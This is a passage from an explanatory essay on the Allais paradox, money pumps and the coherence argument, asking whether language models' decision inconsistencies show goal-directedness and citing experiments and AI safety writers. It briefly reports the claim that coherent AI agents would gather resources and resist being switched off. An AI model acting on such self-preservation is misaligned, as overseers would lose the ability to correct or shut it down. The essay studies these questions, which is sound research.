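Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give Abigail the treat, although she had no preference between the children before the toss. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. Once outcomes are described as fair or unfair,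 the past matters only through the outcomes. This reply is convincing for the treat, but it leaves Machina free to say that the Allais chooser also cares about something that a list of dollar amounts omits. Gustafsson therefore has to add that some of these concerns, such as caring about a past plan for its own sake, are irrational.

The economist Peter Hammond derived independence without relying on a trader who exploits the agent. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* assumes that choices depend only on their consequences, and that everything relevant to the decision, including regret, counts as part of a consequence. It also assumes that an agent partway through a decision tree chooses as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem, and that these rules apply to every possible finite tree.

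In the Allais case, suppose the agent prefers a certain $1 million to a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. By the rule about the rest of the tree, it must make the same choice after surviving an 89% risk of getting nothing. If it plans that choice in advance, it is in effect choosing an 11% chance of $1 million over a 10% chance of $5 million. If only consequences matter, it must also prefer the 11% chance when the two gambles are offered directly. Hammond's argument leads to expected utility if we add an assumption about continuity. McClennen and Machina reject the rule about the rest of the tree. A sophisticated chooser with Allais preferences follows the rule, but chooses differently when the same consequences are offered in one stage instead of two.

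*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) instead questions whether the agent has ended up badly by its own standards. If an agent values an uncertain prospect in its own right, and not just for what it may lead to, its fees may have bought something it values. One of Yudkowsky's readers similarly said that he would pay both pennies and regret them no more than the cost of insurance he turned out not to need.

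### Buchak's defence of risk-weighted choice

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends people who care more about what happens in the worse cases than expected utility allows. In her theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also sets out, a person starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much:

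REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(P(xᵢ or better)) · (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)),

where the outcomes run from worst to best and the sum starts at the second. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. Buchak's example is Rhoda, who uses r(p) = p², so that unlikely gains count for less. Suppose nothing has a utility of 0 for her, $1 million has 1, and $5 million has 2.

| Option | Calculation | Value to Rhoda |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
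| B: 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million | 0.99² + 0.10² | 0.990 |
| C: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11² | 0.012 |
| D: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.10² × 2 | 0.020 |
| 10-in-11 chance of $5 million | (10/11)² × 2 | 1.65 |

Rhoda has the Allais pattern, but she prefers the 10-in-11 gamble to the certain $1 million, so the swap-back pump fails against her even if she never looks ahead. The coin pump still works if she is sophisticated.

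She will also turn down free information. Suppose someone offers to tell her, before she chooses between A and B, whether the number is 11 or lower. If it is, she will choose B, because she prefers the 10-in-11 gamble. If it is not, both options pay $1 million. Accepting the information therefore gives her the same prospects as B, worth 0.990, while refusing it lets her choose A, worth 1. She should refuse even if the offer comes with a bonus too small to make up the difference. Yet if she took the bonus, heard the answer and still chose A, she would have A plus the bonus in every case. Her preferences also violate the dominance form of the sure-thing principle. She prefers A when she does not know whether the number is 11 or lower, even though B is better for her if it is and just as good if it is not.

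Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a series of acts when another available series would turn out better whatever happens, but she denies that a sophisticated Rhoda does this. If Rhoda cannot control her later choice, "take the bonus and then choose A" is not available to her at any single time. The Rhoda who chooses now and the Rhoda who chooses later are then like two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who can both act rationally and still reach a result that is worse for both. If Rhoda can control her later choice, she can be resolute and collect the bonus. Rachael Briggs, whose argument Buchak is answering, replies that a series of acts can be available even if a person can never choose all of it at one time.

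This defence may show that Rhoda is not irrational, but a sophisticated Rhoda still does not get the bonus. The lost money matters to someone who deploys an AI agent and pays its costs, whether or not the agent was irrational at any particular moment.

### Paying to know and paying not to know

Ambiguity aversion can make an agent even less willing to receive information. The maxmin agent in the three-colour urn problem would rather not learn whether the ball is yellow, because it would then switch from a bet with a 2/3 chance of winning to one whose chance could be as low as 1/3. If the agent values money linearly, it would pay up to about $33 of the $100 prize not to be told. Paying leaves it worse off for certain than hearing the answer for free and keeping its original bet.

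The disjunction effect can lead to the opposite mistake, paying for information that won't change the choice, as the students did when they paid to postpone the Hawaii decision. The online shop's agent would make this mistake if it paid 5 credits to see the website's answer and then moved to the larger server whatever the answer was. It would be certain to lose the 5 credits. This argument doesn't depend on a series of trades or a theory of planning, only on the assumption that the agent does not value knowing the result, or having a reason for its choice, for its own sake.

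### What carries over to language models

If each offer arrives in a separate call with no stored notes, the prompt contains only what the language model holds and what the trader proposes. The model cannot anticipate offers, follow a plan or take account of risks that the prompt leaves out. The product's design therefore rules out the replies of McClennen and Machina, whatever the model's preferences are.

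A model with the necessary preferences would lose money to the swap-back pump in this setting. Gustafsson would not count the loss as evidence of irrationality, because the trader has a record of past offers that the model lacks, and even a perfectly rational agent can lose to someone better informed. Losing this way would still be a practical weakness in the product.

If the whole conversation stays in the prompt, the model could behave like any of the choosers above. The two trades in the table below, which both use Allais's amounts, would help tell them apart. The table's predictions are for an agent that has the Allais pattern and prefers a certain $1 million to the 10-in-11 gamble.

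| How the agent chooses | Starts with an 11% chance of $1 million | Starts with a 10% chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| One offer at a time | Pays to swap, then pays to swap back | Accepts the free swap if it comes |
| Sophisticated | Refuses to swap | Pays to cancel the free swap |
| Resolute | Pays to swap and keeps the gamble | Refuses both offers |

A researcher could run both trades in separate calls, with the history in the prompt, and with all the offers fully described at the start. Presenting the last offer both alone and after its history would test whether past risks affect the model's choice. Some runs should include an unrelated history of the same length as a control. The researcher should also offer every paid swap in reverse, because a model that accepts offers at random will also lose fees, but it will pay as readily to swap in either direction.

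No known published experiment has run such a money pump on a language model. Gustafsson cites evidence that people do not let a trader pump them repeatedly. He thinks this supports his argument, because people who change their preferences to stop the losses seem to have learned the argument's lesson. A model without memory between calls cannot learn from earlier losses, so a trader could repeat the same trades indefinitely.

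### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

The closest evidence comes from a 2026 experiment that made 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of gambles, each pairing a safer gamble with a good chance of a modest prize and a riskier one with a small chance of a larger prize. In separate calls without memory, the models chose between the two gambles and named a selling price for each. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people often choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one.

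The models often did the same. These are the results for the main prompt format, averaged over the four models.

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| All inconsistent pairs of answers | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Least inconsistency that the rates allow | 34.2% | 27.1% |

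Random answers could also produce a total near 50%, since two coin tosses disagree half the time, so the last row counts only the conflicts that must occur however a researcher pairs the runs. For example, if a model chooses the safer gamble in 80% of runs but prices it higher in only 35%, at least 45% of its answers must conflict. With only ten samples per question, chance alone could produce an average of up to about 18% in that row, well below the observed figures. The errors are also mostly in the same direction. The models made few mistakes on eight extra pairs in which one gamble was plainly better, so they could usually compare gambles correctly.

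All four models were more consistent at the highest reasoning setting, Claude most of all and GPT-5.5 least. The inconsistency may arise because a request to choose draws attention to the probabilities, while a request for a price draws attention to the prizes. The models may also have learned the pattern from published examples.

These reversals violate the requirement that the ranking of two options should not depend on whether someone asks for a choice or a price. That requirement is more basic than the sure-thing principle. The reversals do not violate the sure-thing principle itself, because the questions do not compare a known event with an unknown one or change a consequence that both gambles share.

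A trader could exploit the difference without any staged draw. An 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $40 are each worth $8 on average. Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble over the riskier one, but values the safer one at $8 and the riskier one at $9. It starts with the riskier gamble.

| Trade | Model's cash after the trade | Model holds |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 10 cents to swap for the safer gamble | −$0.10 | Safer gamble |
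| Sells the safer gamble for $8 | $7.90 | Nothing |
| Buys the riskier gamble for $8.90 | −$1.00 | Riskier gamble |

The model has its original gamble back and has lost $1 before anyone has drawn a prize. This pump works only if the model would pay nearly as much for the riskier gamble as it would ask when selling it. The experiment measured only selling prices, and people often demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it. If the model would pay no more than $8 for the riskier gamble, the trader could not make it lose money this way.

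Different ways of asking can also produce conflicting answers when no outcome is uncertain. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels with listed prices. It checked whether a single set of dollar values could explain a model's answers to several types of question, and found persistent inconsistencies, especially across question types. An agent that ranks offers with one prompt and sets its bids with another could therefore contradict itself in an ordinary purchase.

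## What do violations say about whether a model pursues goals?

Money pumps matter to AI safety researchers because of the coherence argument, which uses them to predict what very capable AI systems will be like. It has four steps:

1. An agent that breaks the axioms of expected utility will accept avoidable losses in some series of choices.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will not accept avoidable losses.
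3. So sufficiently capable agents will behave as if they maximise expected utility.
4. So they will be goal-directed, meaning that they choose actions because those actions bring about certain outcomes, across varied circumstances.

People who make the argument often add that such agents would gather resources and resist being switched off. Critics have disputed each of the argument's four steps. If all four hold, an Allais pattern suggests that a model is not yet an agent of this kind, and the pattern's disappearance from later models would be a warning.

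### Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's versions

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in a talk, published as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009). He claimed that any agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility is open to exploitation, which he defined as losing resources with no compensating benefit by the agent's own values.

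Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). One of his examples is a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. An administrator who pays for the transplant but not the machine could swap them, save two more lives and have $900,000 left. To avoid such waste, the administrator has to act as if there were a single price for a life, even without thinking of one. Yudkowsky then extends the idea to gambles with a version of his switch pump.

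Yudkowsky's argument is more careful than the four steps suggest. He concedes in a footnote that his examples are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs. He also accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He concludes that if people couldn't see an advanced AI wasting resources, it would be natural for them to describe it, at least approximately, in terms of expected utility. People can still see plain inconsistencies in today's language models, so the violations in earlier sections do not contradict him.

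### Does every violation lead to a loss?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first step in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), which examines the theorems that writers on AI safety often cite in support of it. According to Savage's theorem and a similar one by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if it satisfies certain axioms. Neither theorem is about losses. Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that lose for certain, restrict an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky calls the real argument, connects avoiding dominated policies with maximising expected utility. However, it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

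The remaining support comes from money pumps, which need assumptions of their own. Thornley focuses on completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they are indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make them prefer it. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

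An agent with a gap might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Following this rule never requires it to act against a preference, because it has no preference between the album and the egg. This makes Thornley's rule easier to defend than McClennen's resolute choice, which can require an agent to act against what it now prefers.

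The objection also affects independence, because Gustafsson's money pumps against the other axioms assume complete preferences. Levi's analysis showed that the Allais choices may come from gaps in an agent's preferences. If they do, these pumps give no reason to expect a capable agent to stop making those choices.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, suspects that a money-pump argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is to predict an AI's behaviour rather than judge its rationality. One reason to agree is that an agent following Thornley's rule can appear to have complete preferences. After giving up the egg and the dollar for the album, it will always refuse the egg alone, just as it would if it preferred the album to the egg. The rule also requires a record of past offers, which a language model lacks when each offer arrives in a separate call.

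Bales raises a different objection to the first step. No money pump supports continuity, an axiom that rules out, for example, refusing a risk no matter how small it is. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid some disaster whether its chance is 10% or one in a trillion. That may be unwise, but it does not guarantee a loss. Bales thinks the argument can be repaired, perhaps by adopting continuity as a simplifying assumption.

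### Would capable agents avoid the losses?

The argument for the second step is that developers, competition and AI systems themselves will all push AI to become more competent, and that being exploitable is a kind of incompetence. Bales doubts that this pressure would remove every violation. Companies face strong competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies keep majority voting, presumably because nobody exploits the cycles much or because voting has other advantages.

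More intelligence may make the axioms harder to satisfy. Bales cites evidence that many animals come close to satisfying them, while people break them in various ways. An agent that notices more features of the world can have preferences about more things, so its preferences have more ways to conflict.

Bales then argues that an agent loses nothing from a money pump that nobody runs, and that someone who wants to exploit the agent can instead lie to it or threaten it, which also works on expected-utility maximisers. He adds that removing every inconsistency takes computation and development effort that could have improved something more useful, such as the agent's understanding of financial markets. He concludes that the pressure will push AI towards expected utility mainly in common situations, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk.

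Language models may face more of this risk than Bales's examples suggest. Anyone can map a public model's preferences by asking it thousands of questions, and every copy is likely to have the same weakness. If companies let such models trade or negotiate with strangers, a pump that earns a few cents from each copy could be worth running. This gives developers a reason to fix violations that lose money in trading, but not an Allais pattern that appears only in questionnaires.

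### Almost any behaviour can maximise some utility

Even if capable agents do behave as expected-utility maximisers, it may tell us little about their goals. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

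The agent always scores 1, so it maximises U. This holds even for a robot that twitches at random, which nobody would describe as pursuing a goal. Shah concludes that describing a system as an expected-utility maximiser does not imply that it is goal-directed. He leaves open the possibility that future AI will have goals, since people may build goal-directed systems on purpose, but that is a prediction about people and does not follow from the axioms. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts that coherence does not logically require goals.

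Shah's construction works because the axioms don't specify what counts as an outcome. Decision theorists call this the problem of outcome individuation: how finely should outcomes be distinguished? With Allais's amounts, suppose that getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed $1 million is a separate outcome, worse than ordinary nothing because of the disappointment. Suppose also that this outcome has a utility of −5, ordinary nothing has 0, $1 million has 1 and $5 million has 1.5.

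| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 |
| B: 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million | 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.89 × 1 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.99 |
| C: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 |
| D: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.15 |

Someone with these utilities maximises expected utility by picking A and D. So the Allais pattern violates independence only if we describe outcomes purely as amounts of money. But if we can describe outcomes more finely whenever a choice looks inconsistent, no choice will count as a violation and the theory will predict nothing.

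Yudkowsky considers a similar defence, that a person might value the feeling of certainty for its own sake. He grants that people may have such values, but thinks it unwise to give up a good chance of another $4 million for a minute of reassurance. His objection is advice about what to value, so it does not show that the person's choices are incoherent.

### Utility that depends on what did not happen

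Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, describe outcomes more finely in a disciplined way. They let utility depend on what the chosen option pays and also on what the rejected option would have paid. For the common-ratio choices they use a formula from regret theory, which the economist David Bell helped to develop in 1982:

u = y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − y′)),

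where y is the payment from the chosen option, y′ is what the other option would have paid, and λ sets the strength of regret. If y is below y′, the person feels regret, which grows steeply with the amount missed. If y is above y′, the person gets a little extra satisfaction. With λ = 0.003 and a separate draw for each option, the four options have these values:

| Option | Average payment | Effect of regret and satisfaction | Total |
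|---|---|---|---|
| A: $3,000 for certain | 3,000 | −15 | 2,985 |
| B: 80% chance of $4,000 | 3,200 | −1,620 | 1,580 |
| C: 25% chance of $3,000 | 750 | −24,414 | −23,664 |
| D: 20% chance of $4,000 | 800 | −1,620 | −820 |

The person chooses A over B and D over C, which is the usual human pattern. B is unattractive because it risks getting nothing when A guaranteed $3,000. C is even less attractive because it carries a 15% chance of getting nothing when D would have paid $4,000.

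Koch and colleagues show that these choices satisfy independence once outcomes include what did not happen. If outcomes are only amounts of money, C is a 25% chance of A and otherwise nothing, and D is a 25% chance of B and otherwise nothing. Independence applies because the "nothing" is the same in both. If outcomes also include what the other option would have paid, getting nothing from C when D would have paid differs from getting nothing from D when C would have paid. C and D then no longer share a common part, so preferring A to B does not commit the person to preferring C to D. Koch and colleagues also prove that adding one axiom, under which the unchosen option's payment does not matter, restores ordinary expected utility.

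Unlike Shah's all-purpose utility function, this formula makes predictions that could be wrong. Suppose one draw from 100 tickets settles both C and D, with C paying on tickets 1 to 25 and D on tickets 1 to 20. D then pays only when C also pays, so choosing C can no longer lead to the worst regret. The formula gives C a value of about 746 and D about 395, so it predicts that the same person chooses C. Savage's ticket version of the Allais problem also uses a single draw. Both options pay the same on the shared tickets, so those tickets cause no regret and the formula again predicts consistent choices.

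A researcher could ask a language model to choose between C and D twice, once with separate draws and once with a single draw. If a model that prefers A to B still chooses D when there is a single draw, this formula does not explain its choices. If it switches to C, its violation was consistent with caring about missed payments. That result would not show whether the model cares about them or has only learnt how people describe regret.

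An agent can satisfy the axioms in the finer description and still lose money. Koch and colleagues show that if we look only at the payments the agent receives, preferences of this kind can violate transitivity. They can also lead to strange choices. In an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, a player chooses between a game of Russian roulette with a 5/6 chance of survival and one with a 6/7 chance. The utility function assigns 1 point if the player chooses the more dangerous game and survives when the safer one would have killed them, and half a point in the reverse case. The more dangerous game then scores 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and the safer one 0.5 × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42, so maximizing expected utility means choosing the more dangerous game.

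Koch and colleagues reply that the same utilities can be reasonable for a judge who thinks imposing bail needlessly is worse than releasing someone who reoffends. Both positions suggest that we cannot use the axioms alone to tell a sensible agent from an absurd one, because the difference depends on what the agent values.

### Grace's reply

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepts that a twitching robot could be coherent, but argues that the coherence argument is still useful if it makes some behaviour more likely, even if it rules none out. Grace also argues that whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function that fits its actions.

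In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then saves $1 by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that is no better than the one for $5. The program has a reason to change if its goals are for the user to have money and a good membership and it weighs the two inconsistently, though an observer could instead suppose that its goal was exactly this series of purchases.

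Grace describes three ways such pressure could act: an agent might correct itself, its makers might correct it or select more consistent versions, or consistent agents might outcompete the others. She guesses that the result will usually be a less wasteful version of the same agent. A program that values a red ball at between 10 and 15 blue ones will more likely settle on 12 than start wanting a particular sequence of trades. The program will then pursue what it wants more effectively, and so be more goal-directed, because it no longer works against itself.

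An owner's preferences also limit how far fine-grained utilities can justify an AI's choices. Suppose the owner will not pay $13 for a red ball, but the AI pays $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI's choice is consistent with its own preferences, but the owner and the AI together have wasted money, so the owner has a reason to change the AI.

Grace does not claim that the pressure is strong. She notes that people remain inconsistent on the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years. She also accepts that the argument may not apply to a system with nothing like a preference inside it.

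The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who agrees with Shah, replied that researchers first need to explain what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser, if behaviour alone cannot define it. He thinks this explanation is needed more than a better argument for expecting coherence. Grace's account depends on internal preferences, and she admits that it is unclear exactly what counts as one. This is a serious difficulty for language models, whose apparent preferences can change with the order of the options. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez calls Shah's argument sound but argues that it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals.

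### Does a violation show that a model has no goals?

People can violate independence and still have goals. The survey by Toubia and colleagues implied that many Americans would violate it, and Americans plainly have goals. *AI prediction case study 5* also uses people to argue against Omohundro, noting that they are "certainly not expected utility maximisers" and that many do not show the drives he expected of advanced AI, such as constantly trying to become more rational.

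Theories that permit violations also describe agents with goals. Buchak's Rhoda violates independence, but she wants money and chooses acts for the money they may bring. A maxmin agent that avoids Ellsberg's unknown urn also wants to win the prize. Independence restricts how an agent combines the chances of different outcomes, so an agent can violate it and still care a great deal about the outcomes.

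In Zhang's time-travel stories, Claude Sonnet 5.5 pursued a clear goal while handling information badly. It nearly always achieved its assigned goal when reading the record was harmless, but it often read records that could ruin its chances.

Some inconsistencies are stronger evidence than others that a model has no relevant goal. The instruction-tuned Olmo3-7B mostly chose between Ellsberg's urns by the order in which they appeared, so its answers are little evidence of whether it preferred one urn to the other. An Allais pattern that survives changes of wording and order, and shifts sensibly as the prizes change, points more toward a goal, because the model would be responding to outcomes in a stable way, though not the way expected utility describes. A count that adds the two kinds of inconsistency would therefore be a poor measure of how goal-directed a model is.

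### Does compliance show that it has them?

A spreadsheet that multiplies payoffs by probabilities and marks the largest total satisfies independence on every gamble entered into it, but it does not try to obtain the payoffs. A language model can pass a test of independence in the same way, especially if it is told to maximise its monetary gain, as in the test by Tak and colleagues. Even without such an instruction, a model may calculate expected values because its training text presents that as the right way to answer questions about gambles.

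Passing a test is weak evidence that a model pursues goals if models without goals pass nearly as often. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of goal-directed models pass and 85% of other models do. Someone who starts at even odds should then raise the probability that a passing model is goal-directed to only 90/(90 + 85), or about 51%. A test would be more informative if a model could not pass it by calculation. For example, it could measure whether a model keeps working towards the same outcome when the prompt no longer mentions that outcome and the first route to it is blocked.

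### *Utility Engineering*

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to find coherent values in language models. They asked models to choose between many pairs of briefly described outcomes, then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for random variation in the answers. In more capable models, preferences were more decisive and contained fewer cycles, and the fitted utilities predicted choices better. They concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

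They also tested expected utility directly. Some of the options were lotteries over the other outcomes, so each lottery L had its own fitted utility, U(L). They compared this with the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which gives an error of

|U(L) − Σ p(o) · U(o)|.

The error was smaller in more capable models, including for events whose probabilities the prompt did not state. When asked open questions instead of being offered two options, more capable models were also more likely to name the outcome with the highest fitted utility. These results are some of the strongest evidence for the trend that the coherence argument predicts.

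A small average error does not rule out the Allais pattern, however. With Tversky and Kahneman's typical human parameters, a person treats an 80% chance of a prize as if it were 61%, a 25% chance as 29% and a 20% chance as 26%. If the prize has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0, the errors are 0.19, 0.04 and 0.06, or about 0.10 on average. A person with these weights makes both of the usual common-ratio choices, even though a researcher might call an average error that small a good approximation to expected utility. To detect the pattern, researchers need pairs of lotteries designed to reveal it.

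A second criticism is that forcing a model to choose between two options can make a preferential gap, in Thornley's sense, look like indifference. A model with a gap still has to pick one option, and the fitted scale then places the two outcomes close together, as it would for an indifferent model. Fitting a single scale therefore assumes completeness instead of testing it. Researchers could test completeness by adding a small bonus to one option. The bonus should decide the choice if the model is indifferent, but it may make no difference if the model has a gap.

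The third criticism is that a utility scale can fit a model's answers to questions about outcomes well without showing that the model acts to bring those outcomes about. Zhou and Ackerman's similar scales predicted models' choices well, but the models did not work harder when promised an outcome they preferred.

### What each side should expect from newer models

The positions imply different predictions about later models, although Shah's is a logical point and implies nothing about how often violations will occur.

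| Position | Expected trend | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro and Yudkowsky | Violations that people can detect and exploit become rarer as models become more capable | Much more capable models still pay for simple pumps that the prompt describes in full |
| Grace | Costly violations become rarer, and models pursue the same outcomes more consistently | Costly violations persist, or they disappear while models become no more goal-directed |
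| Bales | Violations become rarer where they are common or exploited, and persist elsewhere | Harmless violations in rare situations disappear just as fast |
| Thornley | Capable models can keep preferential gaps and still avoid certain losses | In every model that avoids such losses, a small bonus always settles the choice |

The evidence so far is mixed on whether newer or more capable models are more rational. *Utility Engineering* found that more capable models come closer to expected utility, and models are usually more consistent when they reason more. But Bini and colleagues found that newer models were less rational than older ones on questions about preferences. In Zhang and Ma's results, the net Allais pattern shrank with each new DeepSeek version, but those models were imitating people, and even the newest showed a stronger pattern than people do.

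A fall in violations would not by itself favour the coherence argument either, because better arithmetic or more textbook examples in the training text could cause it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure how often models accept a guaranteed loss in unfamiliar tasks without being told to calculate expected values. They would also have to measure how persistently the models pursue an outcome when circumstances change, and compare both results across several generations of the same model family. If Grace's argument is right, persistence will rise as the losses fall, particularly in models whose makers corrected the losses without training them to be more persistent. If the losses fell and persistence did not change, the fourth step of the coherence argument would lose much of its support.
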